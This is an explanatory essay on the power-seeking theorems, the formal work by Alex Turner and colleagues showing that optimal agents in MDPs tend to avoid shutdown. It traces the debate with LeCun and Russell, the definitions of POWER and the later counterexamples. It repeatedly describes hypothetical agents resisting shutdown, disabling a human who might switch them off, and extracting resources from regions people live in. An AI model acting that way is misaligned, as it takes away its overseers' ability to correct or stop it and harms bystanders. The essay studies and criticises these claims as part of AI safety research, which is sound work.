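# The power-seeking theorems: from forum posts to a NeurIPS paper and its author's later doubts

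## What is instrumental convergence, and what would it take to prove it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals would find the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. If the claim is true, a capable machine could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal, which is why it matters in AI safety. At first, the arguments for it used no mathematics. In December 2019 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, began publishing a mathematical version, now usually called the power-seeking theorems. He and four co-authors published the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Less than two years later he described the forum post that had introduced it as "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims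 their designers intend).

### The argument in words

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example was a chess-playing robot. The robot chooses whichever action leads to the most good chess, and it can't play while switched off, so letting someone unplug it is one of its worst options, even though nobody built in a survival instinct. In the accompanying conference talk, which he posted online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied the same reasoning to space, time, free energy and matter, since having more of these helps with almost any goal.

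All this assumes a machine that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal. Omohundro defended this assumption with the expected utility theorem from economics. Under that theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising some utility function can lose resources and get nothing back. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. He thought a system able to inspect and improve itself would find and remove such flaws, and so end up close to the rational agent of the textbooks. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the related point that an agent may lose little by keeping incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet anyone ready to exploit them.

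Bostrom also gave the thesis its usual wording, which is that some instrumental values raise the chance of reaching the goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He used three examples to show how strange a machine's goals could be: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimal places of pi, and making as many paperclips as possible. These goals are unrelated and none includes survival, but a machine that is switched off can't keep working toward any of them. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if it places no value on its own existence.

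Bostrom qualified the thesis more than people who repeat it tend to. The agent's goal has to extend some way into the future. A software agent that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy. An agent without cheap technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources. The thesis lets us predict that an agent will pursue certain intermediate aims, but not what it will do to achieve them. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", since filing a tax return is useful for many human goals but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

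### The 2019 debate

The most prominent objection was to that word. On 26 September 2019, *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argued that people expect clever machines to want control because intelligence was a route to social dominance among our primate ancestors. Animals got the urge to survive and dominate from natural selection. AI systems never went through it, so they have no such urge unless somebody builds it in. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

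This is a fine reply to *The Terminator* but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot has no urges either. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made this point in the comment thread under LeCun's post of the article. He described a toy problem in which a machine gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching it off, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, even though the machine has no hatred or survival instinct.

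LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee (which fits Bostrom's proviso about goals that extend into the future). He added that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and that they could correct the objective when it caused trouble. Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal. He argued that in realistic settings attacking people is risky and there are many other solutions, so attacking is best in only a vanishingly small set of scenarios. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the problem as he had defined it.

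Russell and Zador both had a point. Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to disable a human without having any instinct for power. It doesn't show how common such reasons are, which was the subject of Zador's remark. LeCun's safeguards raise the question of whether engineers can write objectives that remove the reason, and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio thought by the end that the whole dispute came down to that. Turner had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, and wished he had been months further along. He later complained that nobody in the thread had noticed they should be arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about what the machine's objective might be. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the article and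 the debate as examples of the view that the worry comes from treating machines as human, and offers its theorems as a way to settle the point.

### A decision problem small enough to do by hand

Turner's theorems, like Russell's example, use the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. A game in Turner's forum post of December 2019, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

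The agent begins at *start* and can move to either *candy* or *wait*. From *wait* it can move to *chocolate* or *hug*. Once it reaches *candy*, *chocolate* or *hug*, it stays there forever. Each of these five situations is a **state**, and each available move is an **action**. A **reward function** $R$ gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each time step it spends there. A **policy** is a rule for choosing actions, such as "go to *wait*, then to *chocolate*".

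A model of this kind is a **Markov decision process**, or MDP. It consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads to each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the candy game every move always succeeds, but the theorems also cover environments that involve chance.

The last ingredient is the **discount rate** $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts. Reward one step away counts $\gamma$ times as much as reward now, reward two steps away $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted total

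$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. A policy is **optimal** for $R$ and $\gamma$ if no other policy has a higher value.

Suppose candy is worth 0.6, *wait* 0.1, chocolate 0.9 and a hug 0.3. Counting from the first move, going to candy earns $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ in total, while waiting and then taking chocolate earns $0.1+0.9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.5$ the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so candy is optimal. With $\gamma=0.9$ they are 6.0 and 8.2, so waiting is optimal. The optimal policy switches from candy to waiting at $\gamma=0.625$.

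If *candy* is relabelled "switched off", the diagram becomes a crude model of shutdown. The agent can enter the off state, which it can never leave, or take a branch with two possible futures. Under the rewards above, an agent that gives enough weight to the future avoids the off state, even though it gets no reward for staying on as such. But a reward function can just as easily give 1 to the off state and 0 to everything else, and then the optimal policy is to shut down immediately, whatever the discount rate.

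In the theorems, the reward function represents the agent's goal, but in real training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust a program. The trained agent need not be optimal for that reward or aim at it. Turner's later doubts arose from this difference.

### What a proof has to fix in advance

Some reward functions favour shutdown, so nobody can prove that all agents avoid it. A provable claim has to be about most reward functions, and "most" has no obvious meaning when there are infinitely many. One option is to draw the reward function at random and calculate the probability that a given action is optimal. That probability depends on the distribution. If the distribution includes only reward functions that favour shutdown, shutting down is certain to be optimal. In the first drafts, Turner drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The version that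 NeurIPS accepted instead compares reward functions that assign the same values to the states in different orders.

"Power" also needs a definition that doesn't assume the conclusion. If power simply means money or energy, a sceptic can ask why a machine should need either. Turner and colleagues start from a view found in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and turn it into a quantity they write as POWER. This is roughly the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best an agent could do from a given state. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The phrase "tend to seek power" therefore doesn't imply ambition or any other motive.

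A proof must also specify which agents and environments it covers. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, in MDPs with finitely many states where the agent always knows which state it is in. Optimal policies depend only on the environment, the reward function and the discount rate, so the proof needs no assumptions about how the agent works inside. No AI system deployed in the real world is optimal, however. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this gap, left learned policies to future work, and made no claim about when power-seeking by real systems might become plausible.

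### An earlier attempt, with resources built in

Before Turner, Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of Omohundro's claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. The agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. If people live in such a region, it matters whether the agent would leave it alone.

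The theorems imply that an agent won't necessarily leave a region alone just because it doesn't care what happens there. Suppose some course of action in the region returns all the resources it uses and yields extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the agent can supply the initial resources without disturbing its best plan elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy takes the extra resources. If those resources also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. A further theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

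Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of $m$ bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others. If one region has weight zero and the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. Either way, the region's inhabitants are unlikely to get the arrangement of bits they want.

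The two authors say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument convincing. They also note that their agent is a perfect maximiser and stands outside its environment, so the model handles self-preservation awkwardly. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner objected that the result assumes utility functions that depend on resources, and he asked what resources are and why an AI's utility must depend on them. Strictly, utility in the 2016 model depends on the states of regions, and the available actions depend on resources. His objection still holds, though, because the model defines resources as things that widen the agent's choices, so it is not very surprising that the agent collects them. The theorems also don't measure how many utility functions meet their conditions.

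Turner wanted to start with arbitrary reward functions over a Markov decision process (MDP) and derive the value of resources. Money gives a person power on Earth because of the outcomes it lets them reach, but it would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

### Where the work appeared

The work went through four venues that check submissions in very different ways. LessWrong is a public site where members post without prior review and readers vote and comment afterwards. Its users also nominate and reassess older posts in a yearly review. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for alignment researchers, with restricted membership and the same kind of open criticism after publication. arXiv is a repository of research papers. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but they do not referee it, and authors can replace a paper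 with a new version at any time. NeurIPS sends each submission to several anonymous referees, lets the authors reply, and accepts a minority of papers.

- **September 2019:** Zador and LeCun publish their article, and the online debate with Russell follows.
- **December 2019:** Turner publishes his forum post, and the first draft of the paper appears on arXiv.
- **2021:** Turner notes in July that the theorems no longer need independent, identically distributed rewards; NeurIPS publishes *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021).
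- **2022:** Turner completes his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and a follow-up paper extends the theory beyond optimal policies.
- **May 2023:** Turner adds the "practically irrelevant to alignment" warning to his 2019 post.
- **October 2026:** The warning still stands at the top of the post.

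## What did the first posts and drafts claim in 2019 and 2020?

Turner came to the topic of power through his work on side effects. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* belongs to "Reframing Impact", his sequence of forum posts on that problem. A robot sent to fetch a box may knock over a vase on the way, and its designers can't list in advance everything it should avoid damaging. Some researchers hoped to solve this with an impact measure, which is a penalty for changing the world too much, but such a penalty needs a definition of a big change. Turner proposed that an event has a big impact on people if it changes their ability to get what they want. He called this ability attainable utility.

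Many alignment researchers expected an agent with a slightly wrong goal to produce catastrophic results. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it, explains why the results would be disappointing, but not why they would be catastrophic. Turner suspected that the explanation was power, and that an agent with almost any goal would do better by taking control of things that people need for their own goals.

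In the comments, a reader pointed out that an agent making paperclips should be as likely to raise as to lower some arbitrary quantity, such as the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses. Turner agreed, and clarified that people's ability to optimise the quantity generally falls, whether or not the quantity itself does. He planned to use a theory of power to design a better impact measure.

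### POWER as average optimal value

Attainable utility concerns a single goal. Turner defined power by averaging attainable utility over many goals, assuming that the agent would pursue each of them perfectly.

Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the optimal value of state $s$, meaning the discounted total reward that the best policy earns from there under reward function $R$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

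$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Without the fraction and the subtraction, this would be average optimal value. The subtraction removes $R(s)$, the reward for the present state. The agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so the reward doesn't reflect its control over the future.

After the subtraction, the remaining rewards have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This sum grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so without rescaling, average optimal value would too. Multiplying by the fraction $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onward, weighted toward earlier steps. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

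*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offers another way to picture average optimal value. An agent can get from any state to any other, receives a randomly chosen task every so often, and has as much free time as it needs between tasks. It does best to spend that time going to the state with the highest average optimal value and waiting there.

The measure gives intuitive results in simple cases. An agent with no choices has the lowest possible POWER, equal to the average reward of a state. An agent that can reach every state in one step, and stay in any of them, has the highest. If an agent must make a series of forced moves before it reaches a choice, its POWER is a weighted average of the minimum and the POWER at the state where the forced moves end. A longer series gives more weight to the minimum.

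Turner and his co-authors rejected the simpler measure of counting the states an agent can reach, because the count can be the same whether the agent can stay in a good state or has to leave after one step. They also rejected empowerment, an existing measure from information theory, partly because the modeller has to choose a fixed number of steps to look ahead.

POWER assumes perfect play, which leads to an odd result. By this measure, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Version 6 of the paper, from December 2020, suggests a variant that averages over only the policies an agent knows how to find. In its example, an agent could in principle reach five final states, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that hasn't found those two actions can choose among the other three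 states. With uniform rewards, its long-run POWER under the variant is 3/4, compared with 5/6 for an optimal agent. The main theorems still use the original definition.

### The waiting game, with random rewards

The candy game from the previous section shows how the definition works. The agent can go from *start* to *candy* or *wait*, and from *wait* to *chocolate* or *hug*. Each state now gets an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1.

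The calculation uses the expected value of the largest of $n$ independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that all of them fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the expected value of the largest is $n/(n+1)$. That is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two, and 3/4 for three.

If the agent cares only about the next step, it picks whichever of *candy* and *wait* has the higher reward, so its POWER at *start* is 2/3. If it cares about the distant future, the single step spent at *wait* hardly matters, so it goes to the best of *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug*, and its POWER is 3/4.

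The cases in between also have an exact answer. Let $X$ be the average reward per step from waiting and then choosing the better of *chocolate* and *hug*, which is $(1-\gamma)$ times the reward at *wait* plus $\gamma$ times the better of the other two. Since the reward for candy is uniform, it falls below $X$ with probability $X$. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the expected value of $X$:

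$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{2\gamma}{3}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

A similar calculation gives $\mathrm{POWER}(\textit{start},\gamma)=\frac23+\frac{\gamma^2}{12}$. The values at 0 and 1 below are limits.

| Discount rate | POWER at *start* | Share of reward functions for which waiting is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

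The last column shows what Turner calls **optimality probability**, the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn at random from a given distribution. For a farsighted agent, waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because waiting leads to two of the three final states.

Waiting also leads to more POWER. At *wait* the agent still has two options, so its POWER is 2/3. At *candy* it has none, so its POWER is 1/2. In this game, the action that seeks more POWER is also more likely to be optimal, for every discount rate above 0. But POWER averages how well the agent could do from a state it reaches, while optimality probability measures how often going there is optimal. The claim in the paper's title depended on the two agreeing in general.

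Because "seeking" compares single actions, an agent can gain POWER at one step and lose it at the next. For example, a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime gains POWER, then loses it when he burns the money. Which action seeks more POWER can also depend on the time horizon. If one roommate chooses tonight's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will live next year, the first has more POWER in the short term and the second has more in the long term.

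Optimal agents also don't keep gaining POWER. In the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, an agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER, and an agent that can stay where it is keeps the most POWER by doing so. Optimal agents mostly don't stay put, but give up options to reach the outcome they want, just as people earn money to spend it.

### From Tic-Tac-Toe to shutdown

The first version of the paper appeared on arXiv on 3 December 2019. The early drafts dealt with deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome. Their main results concerned the limit of extreme farsightedness, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For any reward function, the set of optimal policies eventually stops changing as $\gamma$ rises. Policies in this final set are called Blackwell optimal.

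Suppose every path eventually ends in a state the agent never leaves. In the limit, only the reward in that final state matters. If the rewards of different states are independent and follow the same distribution, every final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. If, in addition, no final state can be reached through more than one of the available actions, the probability that an action is optimal equals the share of final states it leads to. So if one action leads to more than $K$ times as many final states as another, it is more than $K$ times as likely to be optimal.

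Turner illustrated this with Tic-Tac-Toe, assigning random rewards to the final boards instead of rewarding a win. In one position, five moves end the game immediately and a sixth leaves five possible final boards. The sixth move is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each of the others for 10%. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Most random reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though they are not based on the game's scoring rules.

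The drafts then apply the result to shutdown, using a small map from Russell's textbook. The map has eleven states, and the agent can stay in any of them forever. In the textbook, the agent is rewarded for reaching one state and has to avoid another. A different reward function could make the bad state the goal, but Turner and colleagues claim that for any independent, identically distributed rewards, 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell optimal policies that avoid it. If that state represents shutdown, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They add that if the agent would be shut down unless it took some preventive action, taking that action is optimal for the same 10/11 of reward functions, however complex the action is.

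This last point sounds more alarming than it is. The complexity of the action makes no difference because, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, any finite delay becomes negligible compared with an endless future. The conclusion also requires that a preventive action exists. The figure of 10/11 comes from drawing shutdown as one state among eleven. If a modeller instead drew ten distinguishable ways of being switched off and ten ways of staying on, the same theorem would give one-half. Turner defended the single state, writing that no reasonable model in which deactivation is one state could have most agents agreeing to it. That is true under his assumptions, but the argument then depends on the number of states, and mathematics alone can't establish whether that number is right.

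He did warn readers about a related problem, that the result depends on what the agent can do. Driving to the nearest airport is usually a good start for someone who wants to reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible, but not for someone whose private jet can take off from anywhere.

### Independent, identically distributed rewards

All the drafts up to version 6 keep the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID). Without a restriction like this, a modeller could choose a distribution that makes any action look convergent.

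But IID rewards are a strange model of a goal. Two states of the world that differ only in the position of one chair get unrelated rewards. Real goals have structure. A person who wants a clean room is indifferent to most other facts about the world, and likes many similar states about equally. Turner acknowledged that realistic tasks don't have IID rewards, and presented the work as basic theory to build on.

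Turner and colleagues also suspected that the conclusion would hold for more plausible goals. Their examples rewarded an agent every time it cleaned a room, created a vaccine for a deadly virus or made coffee. A deactivated agent can't collect any of these rewards. This argument is reasonable, but it repeats Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and doesn't use the theorems. Each example also rewards the agent "every time", so the goal already extends into the future, as Bostrom required. The argument would be harder to make for an agent rewarded for only one cup of coffee.

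Results about random goals also may not apply to goals that somebody chose. Version 6 states that its theorems do not show how hard it is to prevent power-seeking by rewarding good behaviour, since doing so changes the distribution of reward functions. It suggests that prevention would be hard. LeCun and Russell had disagreed on this question in 2019, and the drafts left it open.

### The resource claim and version 6

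Version 2 of the paper went beyond shutdown and claimed that farsighted agents will usually acquire resources. Later drafts reduced this to a conjecture. By version 6, Turner and his co-authors wrote only that, extrapolating from their results, they believed Blackwell optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

A state in these models is a snapshot of the entire world, with no separate entry for money or energy. Deriving resource-gathering from the theorems requires showing that the futures in which the agent has more resources contain more final outcomes, counted from its current state. Whether they do depends on the environment, and nobody has written down an MDP for the real world. Turner conceded a version of this point in a comment soon after publishing the post, saying that an agent won't necessarily head for a state just because it offers more resources.

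The paper's authorship, title and theorems changed over its first year. The drafts under the original title had four authors: Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and Prasad Tadepalli. Smith had written the code that computed POWER in small environments, which saved Turner from working out many of the integrals by hand. By version 6, Andrew Critch had joined as an author, the title no longer included the word "Farsighted", and the theorems covered environments that involve chance.

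The title could drop the word "Farsighted" partly because version 6 contains a result for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. It applies when an agent must choose between two branches that share no states, and the larger branch contains an exact copy of the smaller one plus some further useful options. Entering the larger branch then seeks more POWER and is more likely to be optimal. With IID rewards, swapping the rewards of the smaller branch with those of its copy doesn't change their distribution, so the two are equally likely to contain the best plan. The extra options can only make the larger branch more likely to contain it. The condition is hard to meet because the copy has to match the smaller branch step for step. The theorem in the paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2021 relies on the same swap but no longer needs the IID assumption.

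Critch also asked Turner what was converging in "instrumental convergence", since the definition involves no limiting process. In response, Turner proposed the term "robust instrumentality" and used it in version 6. The new term did not catch on, and he later restored the old one in his post.

### The claim that Turner withdrew

The post originally claimed, without conditions, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner later wrote that the claim rested partly on a result he had misinterpreted. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Shah, his co-author, pointed out the mistake. Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation.

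The original post stated that if one move contributes more than twice as much power as another, it is more likely to be optimal. In the comments in December 2019, a reader asked where the factor of two came from. Turner answered with the example of a city whose residents each pay between 50 cents and a dollar in tax. If the western half pays \$99 in total and the eastern half pays \$1, at least 99 people live in the west and at most two in the east. Similarly, the agent's POWER at its current state is a sum of contributions from different possible futures. Each contribution is the probability that the future is the best one, multiplied by the average reward when it is. With uniform rewards, that average lies between 1/2 and 1, so a contribution more than twice as large must come with a higher probability.

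Turner later marked this comment as one he no longer endorses, though the arithmetic works when only the final state matters. The comment is about how much each future contributes to the agent's current POWER. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about how much POWER the agent will have after it moves, which would be false. One of the drafts under the original title already contained an example in which the move to the state with more POWER was half as likely to be optimal as the alternative.

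Turner rewrote much of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* for LessWrong's review of 2019 posts, about a year after they appeared, and added a review of his own. He had wondered whether some other result might establish the general claim, but concluded that none could because there are counterexamples.

In one of them, the agent starts at state 1 and can go either up to state 2, where it stays forever, or right to state 3. From state 3 it moves to state 4, where it chooses between states 5 and 6, which are also final. It can't turn back. State 2 offers no further choices and state 3 leads to one, so any sensible definition of power should rank state 3 higher.

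Now suppose that rewards are IID but favour high numbers, so that the probability of a reward below $x$ is $x^2$ instead of $x$. The discount rate is 0.12, which makes the agent very short-sighted. The POWER of state 2 is the average reward, 2/3 (about 0.667), and the POWER of state 3 is slightly higher, about 0.683. Yet going up is more likely to be optimal than going right.

This happens because going up gives the agent the same reward forever, while going right gives it a mixture. Per step, the value of going right is

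$$Y=(1-\gamma)R(3)+\gamma(1-\gamma)R(4)+\gamma^2\max\{R(5),R(6)\}.$$

At $\gamma=0.12$, the choice between states 5 and 6 has a weight of only 0.0144, so the additional option adds very little. The rest of $Y$ is an average of two rewards, which tends to lie nearer the mean than a single draw. With this distribution the mean is about 0.67 but the median is about 0.71, so a single draw exceeds the mean more often than not. Going up therefore wins slightly more often, although going right does better on average because it sometimes wins by a larger margin.

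In the same environment, other assumptions lead to different results. Two of the three final states lie to the right, so if the agent is very farsighted, going right is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed, going right is optimal with probability $\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{6}$, so it is more likely to be optimal than going left at every discount rate above 0, including 0.12. Whether an action counts as convergent can therefore depend on the distribution of rewards as well as on the environment, which Turner and colleagues prove as a theorem in version 6. The theorem weakens the claim in one earlier draft that instrumental convergence comes from the structure of the environment.

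The first counterexample uses a short-sighted agent and an unusual distribution, but version 6 has a second one that works for a farsighted agent and any continuous IID distribution. The agent starts at $A$ and can go to $B$ or directly to $C$. At $B$ it can stay forever or continue to $C$, which leads to two final states. The agent can therefore reach three places to settle from $B$ but only two from $C$, so $B$ has more POWER. But if one of the two final states beyond $C$ is the best place to settle, the agent has no reason to pass through $B$. It goes to $B$ only if $B$ itself is best, which is true for one-third of reward functions. Going directly to $C$ is optimal for the other two-thirds.

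This is a more serious problem for the original claim because it doesn't depend on a contrived distribution. An agent may have no use for a state's options if it can reach the same outcomes more directly. As Turner had written in the comments in 2019, what matters is which outcomes each action makes available from the agent's current position.

The rewritten post therefore replaced the general claim with two sufficient conditions. The first is that the agent is farsighted enough and one action gives access to more final outcomes than the other, with no overlap between the two sets. The second is that one branch contains a copy of the other as well as additional options. Avoiding shutdown usually meets the first condition if shutdown is a single final state. Whether gaining money or computing power meets either condition depends on the environment.

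Turner's interpretation of the work changed less than the theorems did. In the rewritten post, he still suggested that power-seeking is why capable, goal-directed agents are so dangerous by default, and wrote of "the rot at the heart of goal-directed agency". He also listed what the results don't establish, including that seeking POWER harms anyone else or is hard to discourage. To explain why he was worried anyway, he compared the situation to having good reason to think that typing random strings will usually blow up your computer and kill you. A person in that position wouldn't start typing a thesis just because a thesis isn't a random string. The comparison holds only if choosing an objective carefully is nearly as dangerous as choosing one at random, and the 2020 theorems covered only random objectives with IID rewards.

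## What does the theorem accepted by NeurIPS in 2021 say, and why is it true?

The paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2021 no longer assumes that rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID). Its theorems apply to any reward function, including one that a designer has chosen carefully, and describe the effect of reassigning its reward values to different states. If one action keeps more options open than another, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. The proof depends on exact definitions of "more options" and "most reward functions", which differ somewhat from their ordinary meanings.

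### Options as ways of spending time

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's options by the different ways it can divide its time among states. Counting reachable states would ignore whether the agent can stay in a state or only pass through it.

An example map has four states. From *start* the agent can go to A, which it can never leave, or to B. At B it can stay forever or move on to C, which it can't leave either, so it has three possible plans. The table shows how much time the agent spends in each state under each plan when the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a visit one step from now counts as 0.9, a visit two steps from now counts as 0.81, and so on.

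| Plan | *start* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Go to B, then to C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Each row is a **visit distribution**. In general, the visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 in the position of the state that the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, for environments where an action can have several outcomes. The entries always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in the table. Turner and his co-authors write $\mathcal{F}(s)$ for the set of all visit distributions available from $s$. The notation $\mathcal{F}(s\mid a)$ means the ones that are available if the agent takes action $a$ at $s$.

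To find the value of a plan, multiply each entry of its visit distribution by the reward for that state and add up the results:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\cdot\mathbf{r},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the rewards. If A is worth 5, B is worth 2, C is worth 1 and *start* is worth nothing, the three plans earn 45, 18 and 9.9. The optimal value is the largest such product over everything in $\mathcal{F}(s)$. Writing value this way separates the environment from the goal. The environment determines which visit distributions are available, and the goal determines which of them is best.

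Some visit distributions can never be the only best one, and Turner and colleagues call these dominated. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states or alternate between them. Alternating is never strictly better than staying in the state with the higher reward. The theorems can often leave out dominated visit distributions.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

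In the map above, going to B seems to leave the agent with more options than going to A. But the two sets of visit distributions don't overlap, because one involves time at A and the other involves time at B and C. The paper compares them by swapping the names of states.

A permutation $\phi$ relabels the states. The theorems use permutations that swap some pairs of states and leave the rest alone, so applying one twice restores the original labels. One set of visit distributions **contains a copy** of another if some such permutation turns every member of the second set into a member of the first.

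Swapping A and B turns the first row of the table, (1, 9, 0, 0), into the second row, (1, 0, 9, 0). So the set of plans through B contains a copy of the set of plans through A, plus the plan that ends at C, which has no counterpart through A.

### What "most reward functions" means

The number of options a choice leaves open doesn't determine what an agent will do. If A is worth 5 and nothing else is worth more than 2, the agent should go to A, even if another choice would leave it more options. POWER and optimality probability don't determine what it will do either, because both depend on which distribution of reward functions the modeller picks.

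The earlier drafts dealt with this by assuming IID rewards, which made them less realistic. Turner and colleagues replaced that assumption with a comparison that can start from any reward function. They rearrange the function's values among the states in every possible way, and the resulting set of reward functions is called its **orbit**.

The table below uses the values 5, 2 and 1 from the example. It sets the reward at *start* to 0 because that reward doesn't affect the choice. The last three columns compare the most the agent can earn through each action when $\gamma=0.9$.

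| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best total via A | Best total via B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 18 | go to A |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 45 | 17.1 | go to A |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 45 | go to B |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 41.4 | go to B |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 45 | go to B |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 42.3 | go to B |

Going to B is optimal in four of the six assignments. (If the 0 also moves around, going to B is optimal in 16 of the 24 assignments.) The original reward function, in the first row, is one of the two exceptions. An agent with that goal goes to A, which is consistent with the theorem.

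The formal definition works like a vote among the members of the orbit. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. Then

$$f_1\ge_{\text{most}}f_2$$

means that in every orbit, at least as many members make $f_1$ strictly larger as make $f_2$ strictly larger. Ties count for neither side. If every state has the same reward, the orbit has just one member, which abstains.

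"Most" therefore means at least half, so an even split is enough. The example produces an even split when $\gamma$ is below 1/4. The agent then discounts later rewards too heavily to pass through a reward of 1 at B to reach a reward of 5 at C. Its choice in the fourth row therefore switches, and the six rows split three to three.

The definition is demanding in another respect, because the inequality has to hold in every orbit. It isn't enough for it to hold for reward functions overall while failing badly for some particular family of goals. The definition also covers a modeller who is unsure of the goal and so has a probability distribution over reward functions. Swapping states turns that distribution into another one, so distributions have orbits too. An IID distribution treats all states alike, so swapping states doesn't change it and its orbit has only one member. The theorem therefore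 implies that this distribution can't favour the action with fewer options, and the corresponding results for IID rewards follow as a special case.

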